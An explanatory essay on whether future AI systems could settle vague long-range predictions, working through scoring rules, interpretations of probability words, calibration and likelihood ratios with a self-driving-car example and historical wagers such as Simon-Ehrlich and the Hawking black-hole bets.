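# Using future AI systems as arbiters of vague, long-range predictions

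## Vague long-range predictions and the idea of an AI arbiter

A vague prediction is a claim about the future whose wording leaves open which outcomes would make it true. "AI will transform the economy within twenty years" is an example, as is much of what politicians, investors and researchers say about the long run. After the twenty years, each side can usually find a reading of the words on which it was right, so the argument continues or fades without being settled. One proposed remedy is an AI arbiter, an AI system that the parties to a past disagreement, or a third person, ask for a verdict on it. Friends, expert panels and the staff of betting sites already give such verdicts. The AI arbiter would preferably be more capable than any AI system that existed when the argument took place.

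### Why important predictions go unresolved

A prediction's resolution is the ruling on whether, or how far, it came true. Many predictions never get one, and the most obvious reason is loose wording. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. He could learn little of value from past forecasting exercises, partly because the forecasts were too imprecise to judge. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no accuracy score that would count as reliable. Another, from 1983, was that large corporate farms under absentee owners would not make up a significant number of farms by 2000, but it didn't specify how large the farms had to be or how many would be significant.

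Some vague forecasts can still be judged, because every reasonable reading of them turns out true or every one turns out false. But Muehlhauser found many forecasts that were true on some reasonable readings and false on others. He adds that turning a vague expectation into a precise forecast often takes considerable skill and effort, especially at long range.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to check, because the necessary information can be hard to find. Suppose the 1983 forecaster had defined a large farm as one of more than 2,000 acres. Someone would still have needed to count farms by size, ownership and management in 2000, and to keep the figures where later readers could find them. Past forecasters also seldom put numbers on their confidence, so even when a forecast was clearly wrong, it is unclear whether they were overconfident or unlucky.

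In *Mantic Monday* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander listed questions about the future that underlie major disagreements. They include whether the AI bubble will pop, whether Donald Trump will turn America into a dictatorship, make it great again, or do something in between, whether policies that permit more housebuilding will lower rents, and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. He notes that some of these are long-horizon, some conditional and some hard to resolve. Several are all three. For instance, the "AI race" has no endpoint that both sides would recognise, and a judge would have to estimate how China would have fared without the chips.

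A conditional prediction can't be scored if its condition never arises. For example, Alexander also asks whether American nation-building in Venezuela, if it happens, will work or backfire. Similarly, at most one of two predictions can be tested when one is about how the economy will do if the Democrat wins an election and the other is about how it will do if the Republican wins. People who made an untested prediction can go on believing it indefinitely.

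Prediction markets, sites where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, pay to have outcomes checked, but most of their business is in questions other than vague, long-range ones. Alexander puts sports at 81% of monthly volume on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, the two best-known sites. He thinks potential solutions exist for the hard questions but sees little reason for anyone to bother with them while sports bets are so lucrative. Markets on world events put great effort into their rules, but Alexander thinks no rule-writer can anticipate every possible state of the world.

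Outside the markets, checking predictions is mostly tedious, unpaid work that few people volunteer for. The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores by hand an old debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI would overtake people. Its author found it painful to search 700 pages for clear predictions, and advises readers to ignore anyone who boasts of a great track record without pointing to specific predictions. With so little checking, pundits who make bold, wrong predictions face no consequences and just make new ones, according to *Design Sketches* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

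### The proposal in outline

In the simplest version of the proposal, the people arguing only have to keep a record of their debate and wait ten or thirty years. Someone then gives the record to a much more capable model and asks it who was right, who was miscalibrated, and who was confused about the question.

In a hypothetical case, two investors argue in 2026 about whether AI shares are in a bubble. One writes that it will end badly, the other that the fundamentals are sound. Over the next few years, prices fall by 40% and recover, and two large lenders fail along the way. A market contract would have needed a threshold, and if that had been a fall of half from the peak, the optimist would have won. An AI arbiter with the investors' forty pages of correspondence might notice that the pessimist had warned about lenders from the start, or that the optimist had conceded a sharp correction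 in the third letter. Much of the appeal and much of the difficulty come from having the arbiter rule on what the two meant, without their having to agree on a definition of "bubble" beforehand.

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The prompt is the text a user gives the model, including instructions and any accompanying documents. The training cutoff is the date after which the model's training data contains little or nothing. For later events, somebody has to supply documents or let the model search the web. But a model with a 2035 cutoff will already have been trained on text about much of what happened after a 2026 debate, and possibly on the debate itself.

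An AI judge is a language model used to evaluate texts, answers or claims. AI developers already use AI judges to grade other models' output in bulk. An AI arbiter is a special kind of AI judge.

A forecaster is "miscalibrated" if their stated probabilities don't match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. If only half happen, the forecaster was overconfident.

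The first attraction of an AI arbiter is its low cost. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents, language models that can search the web and take many steps by themselves, write 1,499 varied forecasting questions and resolve them several months later, work that used to take a great deal of human labour. Forethought estimates that an AI assessment of one person's whole track record, containing hundreds to tens of thousands of claims, would cost between cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on depth. Most of these claims are plainer than the ones an arbiter would face, but even at a hundred times the price per claim, a contested verdict would cost far less than paying a panel of experts to read for a month.

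A model can read 700 pages as readily as seven, and can compare them with economic statistics, news reports and technical papers that no single human referee would get through. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) has already tried something close to this on ten-year-old internet threads.

The last potential advantage of an AI arbiter is that it has no personal stake. The people who know most about an old controversy usually took part in it and have reputations to protect. A model has no money on the outcome, but its developer may, which would matter in a dispute about AI companies. Forethought suggests "flip tests", which swap the company, ideology or client attached to a position in otherwise identical cases and measure whether the model's answers favour its developer.

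Opponents may also have reason to agree on an arbiter early, before anyone knows how events will go. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) observes that people may welcome a strong new method of inquiry while they expect it to support their beliefs, and may oppose it once they learn that it won't. Two sincere opponents in 2026 each expect to win, so they may find it easier to accept the same arbiter then than at any later time.

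There are serious doubts about using an AI as an arbiter. A vague claim may have had no definite meaning, in which case a confident verdict on it would be made up. A judge that has seen the outcome may treat it as having been predictable all along (hindsight bias). Language models are prone to favouring the views or interests of the person they are talking to (sycophancy), and the person asking for the verdict will often be one of the parties. They have other biases too, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. A well-known dispute and the later commentary on it may already be in the model's training data, so that the verdict reflects whichever side wrote more. Whoever picks the model and writes the prompt may be able to steer the result. The loser may also refuse to accept a machine's ruling.

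### Work on AI for better reasoning

The idea belongs to a small recent literature called "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means how people form and check beliefs. Forethought divides the field into two kinds of work. One improves AI systems' ability to find things out relative to their other abilities. The other aims to get people to trust what AI systems find neither too much nor too little. An arbiter needs both, because it can settle a question only if its verdict is correct and people believe it.

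The same essay gives reasons to expect AI to change this kind of work, not just speed it up. Copying software costs nothing, so a good method can go to everyone who wants it. Researchers can also control what information a model is exposed to far better than they can with a person, which lets them run reproducible experiments on which ways of reasoning work. This second point is perhaps more valuable for an arbiter. Nobody can make a historian forget how a war ended to test whether that knowledge coloured their view of the generals, but a model that has never been exposed to the ending is at least conceivable.

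Ozzie Gooen, who leads a forecasting nonprofit called the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, proposes using a standard AI process to resolve subjective questions in prediction markets. Markets avoid these questions because they would have to appoint human judges, whose quirks are hard for traders to predict. Under Gooen's proposal, for example, "Will people generally consider project X a failure in 2026?" becomes a question about the average verdict that a named AI process will return over 20 runs. Before betting, traders can give the process made-up news about project X and see how it would rule, so the eventual verdict should not surprise them.

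This makes the judge predictable, but not necessarily right. A process that always counted a late project as a failure would easily pass Gooen's test. Predictability may be enough for a trader, who mostly wants to know how the contract will pay, but two people who want to know which of them understood the world better need more. Gooen has also suggested leaving some hard evaluations to the much stronger AI systems of the future, which gives up some predictability in exchange for a better judge.

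Averaging over runs matters because a language model can return different verdicts on the same case. Gooen returned to this problem in December 2025 and proposed "opinion fuzzing", which means sampling a model's judgments repeatedly to reduce and explore the variation. His institute moved into maintenance mode in June 2026. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Ozzie Gooen* (2026), his main current project is LongtermWiki, a knowledge base that maps the organisations, debates and track records of the AI safety field. A future arbiter would need access to roughly this kind of record.

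The closest thing to a worked-out design is Forethought's proposal for "reliability tracking". An AI system would compile a public figure's past statements, pick out and date specific claims, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then check the predictions against what happened and combine the results into a rating that readers could inspect in detail. For a vague claim, the best available guess is a weighted average across its plausible interpretations. If a prediction has three readings, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and last come true, it scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

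That is tidy and better than discarding the claim, but most of the judgment now lies in choosing the weights. Someone who thinks the middle reading was obviously the intended one will want to give it a weight of 0.9, which would lower the score to 0.1 or less. No later event can show which weighting was correct.

Forethought considers the technology more or less feasible already and expects the harder problems to be social. People with poor records will have a motive to discredit the ratings, perhaps by setting up rival tools, and may sue. Others may delete predictions that now look wrong, or start saying only dull things. An arbiter avoids some of these problems when both parties to a dispute have agreed to consult it, but not when a third person uses it to judge their old public quarrel.

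Recent evidence suggests that AI systems are very nearly as good as the best people at the related task of making predictions. In a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 94 times in 100. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The contest compares forecasters with each other because a raw hit rate means little. As Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

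The professionals keep some edge. Four of the ten individually outscored every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question. But it would now be hard to argue that AI systems lack the general understanding of world affairs that an arbiter needs. Forecasting contests don't test whether these systems can rule well on loosely worded claims, because someone has already made the questions precise enough to score.

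## What the arbiter has to decide: truth, calibration and confusion

People who ask an arbiter "who was right?" usually want to know three things: whether the predicted event happened, whether each side was about as confident as it should have been, and whether someone had misunderstood the matter. A side can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, and each question needs its own evidence.

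Suppose Ana writes to Ben in 2015 that self-driving cars will "very likely" be "common" in big cities within ten years. Ben calls this "unlikely". He says she underrates rare situations, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, which human drivers handle without much thought but which may be new to a computer. At the end of 2025, they take their letters to an AI arbiter.

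Suppose driverless taxis had filled every big city by then, but only because engineers had spent most of the decade on rare situations. Ana's prediction would have come true by luck, because she had misjudged the problem. Or suppose there were no driverless cars because legislators had banned them after hackers crashed a fleet in 2018. Ben would have been right about the outcome, but for a reason he never gave. We couldn't tell from either case whether Ana is overconfident in general, because that depends on her other predictions.

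### Did the event happen?

Both of them could find support in the real figures for the end of 2025. Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total. In February 2026 it was providing over 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas, according to its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, completed 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025 and peaked at over 300,000 in a week, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu's Net Profit Plummets 65% in Fourth Quarter*. By February its rides had spanned 26 cities, according to KrASIA's *Baidu Q4 results show legacy declines offset by AI growth*.

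Ben can reply that Waymo had only a little over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Passengers could take them on freeways only in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and service in London and Tokyo was still only planned for 2026, according to Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025). Waymo's 400,000 rides a week come to about 57,000 a day. More than 30 million people live in the six metropolitan areas, so even if each made just two trips a day, Waymo provided fewer than one trip in a thousand.

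Whether that counts as "common" is unclear, because people interpret the word very differently. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies in which lay people put numbers on probability words in health information. On average, they took "common" to mean a 59% chance, but individual answers ranged from 10% to 100%. The European Commission's guidelines for drug labels use the word for side effects with a probability of 1% to 10%, and Waymo's share of trips is below even that range.

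But Ana may not have meant a share of trips. Her sentence has at least three reasonable readings:

- Residents of several big cities can routinely hail a driverless car. (True.)
- Driverless cars are a familiar sight in most of the world's big cities. (False.)
- Driverless cars make a sizeable share of big-city trips. (False.)

Let q be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the judge finds the claim true. One way to calculate q is Forethought's weighted average over readings. A judge who weights these readings 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 gets q = 0.4. A judge who thinks Ana was mainly talking about availability might give that reading a weight of 0.7, which makes q = 0.7.

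The deadline also leaves some room for interpretation. Waymo provided 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 and, as Oh reports, had reached 500,000 by some point in 2026, so moving the deadline by a year in either direction would greatly change the evidence. If Ana and Ben waited until 2030 to ask, the arbiter would have to ignore everything that happened after 2025, or at least treat "true, but late" as a separate finding.

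People who grade real predictions make similar choices, often in a few words. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades a forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marks it "False in the relevant sense" and explains that the number of lines, for example, is not a relevant metric. Someone who thought Amodei meant lines of code could accept all of Taylor's facts and still reach a different verdict.

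### How likely is "very likely"?

To compare the two forecasts, the arbiter needs numbers for "very likely" and "unlikely", but people can mean different probabilities by the same words. Sherman Kent, who worked on American intelligence estimates, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

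Later studies find more agreement about Ana's and Ben's words than about Kent's phrase, at least on average. In the pooled results of Andreadis and colleagues, "very likely" means 84%, with study averages from 75% to 93%, and "unlikely" means 18%, with study averages from 13% to 27%. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 people what such words meant in intelligence reports. The average for "unlikely" was 29%, or 22% when people saw the word on its own. Kent's own rule was that "unlikely" means about one chance in four. So 0.75 to 0.9 is a fair range for Ana and 0.1 to 0.3 a fair range for Ben.

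These are averages, but the arbiter has to interpret one person. Individual readings of "unlikely" in the Wintle experiment had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, against 13 for "very likely". Interpretations of negative words generally vary more. Meanings also vary by profession. "Very likely" means 90–100% to the UN's climate panel and 90–95% to the European Food Safety Authority, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. But in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 avalanche professionals took "likely" to mean 50% or less, perhaps because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high for someone about to ski the slope.

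The best evidence of what Ana meant is therefore how she uses probability words elsewhere. If she writes "very likely, maybe 80%" in another passage, the arbiter should use that number. Debaters can remove the need to infer it by putting the number beside the word. When Wintle and colleagues added numbers to the words in the official American scale, the overlap between readers' ranges and the intended ones rose from 32% to 66%, while a link to a table of definitions barely helped.

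### Whose forecast was better?

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

(p − x)²

Lower is better. If Ana said 0.8, she scores 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't.

When a judge finds the claim true only to degree q, the natural extension is to average the two possible scores, with weights q and 1 − q:

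S(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

Call Ana's probability a and Ben's b, with a larger than b. The lone q at the end is the same for both, so it disappears from the difference:

S(b) − S(a) = b² − a² − 2q(b − a) = 2(a − b)(q − (a + b)/2)

Since a − b is positive, Ana has the better score exactly when q exceeds (a + b)/2, the midpoint of the two probabilities.

The midpoint ranges from (0.75 + 0.1)/2 = 0.425, when both words get their lowest values, to (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, when both get their highest. If q is below 0.425, Ben wins however the arbiter reads the words within these ranges, and if q is above 0.6, Ana wins. The reading affects who wins only when q is between 0.425 and 0.6. At q = 0.5, for instance, Ana wins if the words meant 0.75 and 0.1, and Ben wins if they meant 0.9 and 0.3.

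So the judge who settled on q = 0.4 can rule for Ben, and the one who settled on 0.7 can rule for Ana, without working out what "very likely" meant. The judges disagree about what "common" means, and research on probability words won't resolve that. The scoring rule doesn't matter much either. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, widens the contested range only to about 0.39–0.64. If Ana used the climate panel's scale, so that "very likely" could mean any probability up to 1, the upper limit for the Brier score becomes 0.65.

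The size of the win is also worth reporting. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and q = 0.4, Ana scores 0.40 and Ben wins with 0.28. Someone who said 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten both. If the event had clearly not happened, Ben would have won by 0.60 instead of 0.12.

An AI arbiter will probably turn the words into numbers about as well as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested how 19 models interpret eleven probability words. The models put the words in the same order as people do but read most of them, including "unlikely", as somewhat more probable. That would raise the midpoint and slightly favour Ben. In another test, each model turned numbers into words and then turned its own words back into numbers. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the starting numbers by 4.5 percentage points on average. The small model Llama 3 8B was off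 by 28, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

A more serious problem for an arbiter is that a model's reading of the word can depend on whether it treats the attached claim as true. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked people and ten models to judge how confident a speaker was from phrases such as "Maria believes it is likely that…". The models' answers depended on whether the statement was true, far more than people's did. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that both reported scientists finding something "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but described only a "possible link" between vaccines and autism.

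These were 2024 models, and Petridis and colleagues tested newer ones only on isolated words, so it isn't clear how much of the flaw remains. An arbiter that has information about how 2025 turned out could make the same mistake with Ana's "very likely". A sensible precaution is to have a separate run of the model set the numbers from the 2015 letters alone, though its training data may still include the outcome.

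### Why one claim can't show miscalibration

If the arbiter finds Ana's claim false, Ben will have only weak evidence that she is overconfident. A calibrated forecaster misses one in five of her 80% claims. An overconfident forecaster whose "80%" claims come true only 60% of the time misses two in five, so a single miss is twice as probable from her. An arbiter that initially thought the two descriptions of Ana equally likely should therefore move only to odds of 2 to 1 in favor of overconfidence.

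Calibration gets easier to judge with more claims, but only slowly. If someone makes n independent claims, each with a true probability p, the share that comes true has a standard error (its typical distance from p) of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.8, this is about 0.13 with 10 claims and 0.04 with 100. With 10 claims, a calibrated forecaster gets six or fewer right about one time in eight, and the overconfident one gets eight or more right about one time in six. With 100 claims, a hit rate of 60% would be five standard errors below 80%, too far for luck to be a serious explanation.

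Independence is a big assumption in a debate about one subject. If Ana made a hundred predictions about self-driving cars, covering sales, insurance, parking and so on, most of them would depend on how quickly the technology advanced. If each pair of her claims had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error for 100 claims would rise from 0.04 to 0.18, and they would give the arbiter less information than 10 unrelated claims. To say anything firm about Ana's calibration, the arbiter would need her predictions on many different subjects, and few people leave a record like that.

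Vague words also make calibration harder to judge. Suppose 65% of the things Ana called "very likely" came true. The arbiter could conclude that she is overconfident, or that she uses "very likely" to mean 65%. If it infers her meaning from her hit rate, she will be calibrated by definition, so it needs other evidence of what she meant.

### Was someone confused?

Ben also said that Ana misunderstood the problem. Before judging that claim, the arbiter should check whether they disagreed at all. If Ana meant that people would be able to hail a driverless car and Ben meant that such cars would not dominate the streets, both were right, and they were confused only about what question they were discussing.

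If they did disagree, the arbiter can compare how well each view of the problem predicted what was later observed. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed events under one view divided by their probability under the rival view. Multiplying the odds favoring the first view before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

By the end of 2025, roughly speaking, a few large companies ran driverless taxis in a limited set of cities, and most of the growth had come in the last two years. If rare situations were a minor nuisance, as Ana thought, we would have expected driverless cars sooner and in many more places. Ben thought rare situations would delay them for years. If the observed pattern had a probability of 0.1 under Ana's view and 0.4 under Ben's, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favor of Ben's view. An arbiter that started with even odds would then end at 4 to 1 for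 Ben's view, or 80%. If it had started at 2 to 1 for Ana's view, it would end at 2 to 1 for Ben's.

This can go against Ana even if the arbiter finds her prediction true. An arbiter with q = 0.7 would consistently rule both that she made the better forecast and that Ben better understood the obstacles.

But neither of them wrote down the 0.1 or the 0.4. The arbiter has to estimate what each view implied in 2015, and the result depends on how it describes the events. If it considers only that passengers were taking over a million driverless rides a month, it might estimate 0.6 under Ana's view and 0.2 under Ben's, and the odds would swing to 3 to 1 for Ana. The arbiter should therefore use the fullest description available, and the same one for both views, but it will always have some choice about what to include.

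A likelihood ratio also compares only the views it is given. If Ana's view gave the pattern a probability of 0.01 and Ben's gave it 0.04, the ratio would still be 4, although both views had predicted the pattern poorly. Perhaps regulation and the cost of the cars explain the delay better than rare situations do. Ana could add that rare situations proved solvable, since Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. Before declaring Ben right about the cause, the arbiter should consider explanations that neither of them proposed.

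An arbiter can detect some confusion without knowing the outcome. Suppose Ana also wrote in 2015 that cities would "probably" allow driverless cars. The cars can't become common where they are illegal, so her probability for "common" should be no higher than for "allowed". Andreadis and colleagues put "probably" at about 70%, with study averages of 66% to 74%, and "very likely" is at least 75% on the range used here. On ordinary readings, then, her two statements conflict, so at least one is wrong, though the arbiter can't tell which from the conflict alone.

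Her mistake may be only in her choice of words. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published by the CIA, found general agreement on what "probable" means and much disagreement on other expressions. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (2026) describes a quiz in which over 5,000 people ranked pairs of phrases by likelihood and also put a number on each phrase. Some people's rankings conflicted with their own numbers. A gap as small as the one between 74% and 75% is weak evidence of muddled thinking, so the arbiter should look for larger or repeated conflicts.

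There is some evidence that more coherent forecasters are also more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasters built on eight language models with logically related questions. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, a trader can bet against both forecasts and profit whoever wins. The paper measured inconsistency by the profit such a trader could guarantee, and compared it with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions whose answers were already known.

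The most informative check used the rule for conditional probabilities, that the chance of two things both happening should equal the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Violations of this rule correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions that the researchers generated from news articles. The same kind of check applies to Ana. If she thinks permission has a 70% chance and that the cars would have an 80% chance of becoming common once allowed, she should put the chance of both at 56%, which is too low to call "very likely".

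Other checks did much worse. The simplest one, whether the probabilities of an event and of its opposite add up to 1, had a correlation of 0.60 with Brier scores on the first set of questions and −0.36 on the second. Each comparison included only about a dozen forecasters, and better models tend to be better at everything. Scores on a general-knowledge test also tracked forecasting accuracy, though less closely than the best consistency checks did.

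A forecaster can also easily pass several of the consistency checks by saying 50% to everything. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. All this evidence comes from language models, so it may not apply to people. An arbiter can reasonably treat serious inconsistency as a sign that someone hadn't thought the matter through, but it should give Ana little credit for consistency alone.

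### Claims that mean too little

A sceptic could object that much of this is false precision. If Ana never decided what she meant by "common", there may be no fact about whether she was right, and the judge made up q.

That is true of some claims. "Self-driving cars will change cities in ways nobody expects" fits nearly any 2025 one can imagine. Ana's claim is different because she would have had to concede in some outcomes. She would have lost on every reading if no city had driverless cars, and Ben would have lost if they carried half of all passengers in every large city. Between those outcomes is a disputed region, and the real 2025 lies in or near it. Many useful words are vague in this way. "Bald" is meaningful even though some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

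An arbiter could test whether a claim about driverless cars in 2025 means enough to be worth judging by writing short descriptions of twenty possible versions of that year, ranging from no driverless cars to only driverless cars on the road, and asking several independent judges whether the claim came true in each. The claim passes if the judges agree about most of the twenty and fails if their rulings are scattered. Ideally someone would do this before the outcome is known, so that nobody can shape the test around it.

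For the 2025 that actually happened, the arbiter can report a range for q. If reasonable weights give 0.1 to 0.4, Ben made the better forecast despite the vagueness, because the whole range lies below 0.425. If they give 0.3 to 0.7, the arbiter should say it can't tell who forecast better. It might still be able to rule on Ben's complaint, because the meaning of "common" doesn't affect whether rare situations were the main obstacle. Ten years of engineering papers and crash reports would provide evidence about that.

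An arbiter that refuses to rule protects whoever speaks most loosely. It can also use the imaginary 2025s to judge how risky a claim was. If Ana's claim would have counted as true in eighteen of the twenty, including the most plausible ones, she took little risk in making it and deserves little credit if it came true.

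## How people have settled bets and graded forecasters

People sometimes try to settle arguments about the future by betting, which makes them say in advance what would count as losing. Others give their forecasts to someone who scores them. Both methods have produced verdicts on the kind of question an AI arbiter would face, and we know how some of the losers reacted.

### A clear winner and an open question

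In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to exhaust the planet's resources and drive up their prices. The economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to prevent that, and he challenged Ehrlich to bet on any resources he liked. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), they put $200 on each metal and compared inflation-adjusted prices in September 1980 and September 1990. Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference if the basket rose in price, and Ehrlich would pay Simon if it fell.

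All five metals became cheaper. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* puts the fall in the basket's real price at 36% and reports that Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The cheque was for more than 36% of $1,000 because American consumer prices had risen by about 58%. The original $1,000 was worth about $1,580 in 1990 money, and 36% of that is about $569. The bet needed no judge, because anyone could look up the prices.

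People still argue about what the result proved. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (*Luck or skill?*, 2010) reran the bet with the same five metals for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade he bet on was among his fifteen worst, and they conclude that Simon was lucky. Our World in Data scored each metal separately in each decade and found a roughly even split. But it sides with Simon on the larger question, because the metals cost about as much as they did in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year.

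The 61.6% is weaker evidence than it looks. The period from 1900 to 1910 shares nine of its ten years with the one from 1901 to 1911, so the 99 periods contain only about eleven separate decades. The data also end in 2008, after a steep rise in commodity prices. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that Simon would also have won the 1980s with a basket of 42 commodities, so he did not win only because of which metals Ehrlich picked.

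If metal prices rise and fall without any trend, they fall in about half of all decades. If growing scarcity slowly pushes them up, they might still fall in a third. The likelihood ratio, as in the case of Ana and Ben, is then only 1.5, meaning that one fall is 1.5 times as probable on Simon's view as on Ehrlich's. The size of the fall is some further evidence, but we can't tell from ten years of prices whether humanity is running out of resources.

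Simon's original challenge was about costs "in the long run", but Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* points out that such a bet is hard to make because one of the bettors may die before it is settled. Simon died in 1998. Metals were also an odd choice, since much of Ehrlich's work was about food and he had predicted large famines that never came. An AI arbiter wouldn't need a short deadline, because it would have no money to pay out, and it could read what both men had written and rule on the famine predictions directly.

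### When the losers decide

The physicists Stephen Hawking, Kip Thorne and John Preskill have bet on questions that can't be settled by looking up prices. Their first bet was about singularities, places where gravity becomes so strong that the known laws of physics stop working. Black holes normally hide singularities from view, but a "naked" singularity would be visible from outside. Hawking bet £100 to £50 that naked singularities can never form (Hawking, Preskill and Thorne, 1991).

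Hawking conceded his bet against naked singularities in February 1997, but only "on a technicality". Preskill explains in *Black Hole Bets* that Hawking accepted that they can form under very special conditions. Hawking still thought that nature doesn't allow them, according to Caltech's *Stephen Hawking Makes Good On a Bet*. On the same day, Hawking, Preskill and Thorne (1997) signed a new version of the bet limited to "generic" conditions, those that need no exact fine-tuning. It also required the loser to supply clothing with a "truly concessionary message".

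Hawking's wording had claimed more than he intended, so he sensibly paid the original bet and made a new one that stated what he meant. An AI arbiter could rule on both the wording and the intended claim at once, and should say which ruling decides the bet.

A day later, they bet an encyclopedia on whether black holes destroy information. Quantum theory implies that an observer could in principle work out the text of a burned book from the flames and ashes. But Hawking had argued in the 1970s that black holes slowly evaporate, and that the information about what fell in disappears with them. Thorne agreed with him, and Preskill did not. The text of the bet by Hawking, Thorne and Preskill (1997) names no judge, test or deadline.

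In July 2004, Hawking announced a new argument that information survives after all, and he gave Preskill a baseball encyclopedia. Preskill (2004), in *On Hawking's Concession*, writes that he accepted it without being sure he agreed with Hawking's reason for conceding. Thorne refused to concede because he wanted to study the details first. Few physicists accepted Hawking's approach at the time, according to The New York Times' *About Those Fearsome Black Holes?* (2004), which quotes Hawking as saying that Thorne could pay him back later. According to Nautilus' *Why Stephen Hawking's Black Hole Puzzle Keeps Puzzling*, Thorne was right not to concede, because physicists found a new form of the paradox in 2012.

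So two men on the same side of the same bet, with the same evidence, reached opposite conclusions, and neither broke the agreement, because each only had to satisfy himself. This arrangement worked for three friends who bet for fun and knew more about the subject than any referee they could have hired, but it would not work against someone who never admits defeat.

An outside arbiter would also have needed to know what would settle the bet. The blog post *The Entropy of Lost Bets* points out that even a complete quantum theory of gravity in which information survives might not describe our universe. The parties could have asked an arbiter whether information survives, or whether most physicists thought it did. In 2004, a good arbiter could have tried to answer the question about physicists, but should have declined to rule on the physics itself.

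### Precise terms, badly chosen

In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study AI progress, offered a bet with very precise terms. An internet forum post had put the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years above 30%, which they thought far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would occur by 1 January 2026. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) They also offered a version with a 2030 deadline, at 3 to 1 in their favour. One person took the first bet, at $500 each, and another put $1,500 against their $500 on the second.

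Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, and both paid, although neither had yet lost under the terms. Barnett thought he would very probably lose, and that if he won it would be on a technicality. One of the winners accepted the money on the understanding that he might return it if events turned out unexpectedly.

Now that the first deadline has passed, the early concession looks right. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI's o1 had scored over 90% on a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark in 2024. These results meet two milestones, although the loser could have objected that the MATH score covered only a sample of the benchmark.

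Barnett also went through the milestones one by one and explained what he had got wrong.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run with over 10^30 operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion | Computing power was doubling every six months, which would pass the mark easily |
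| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
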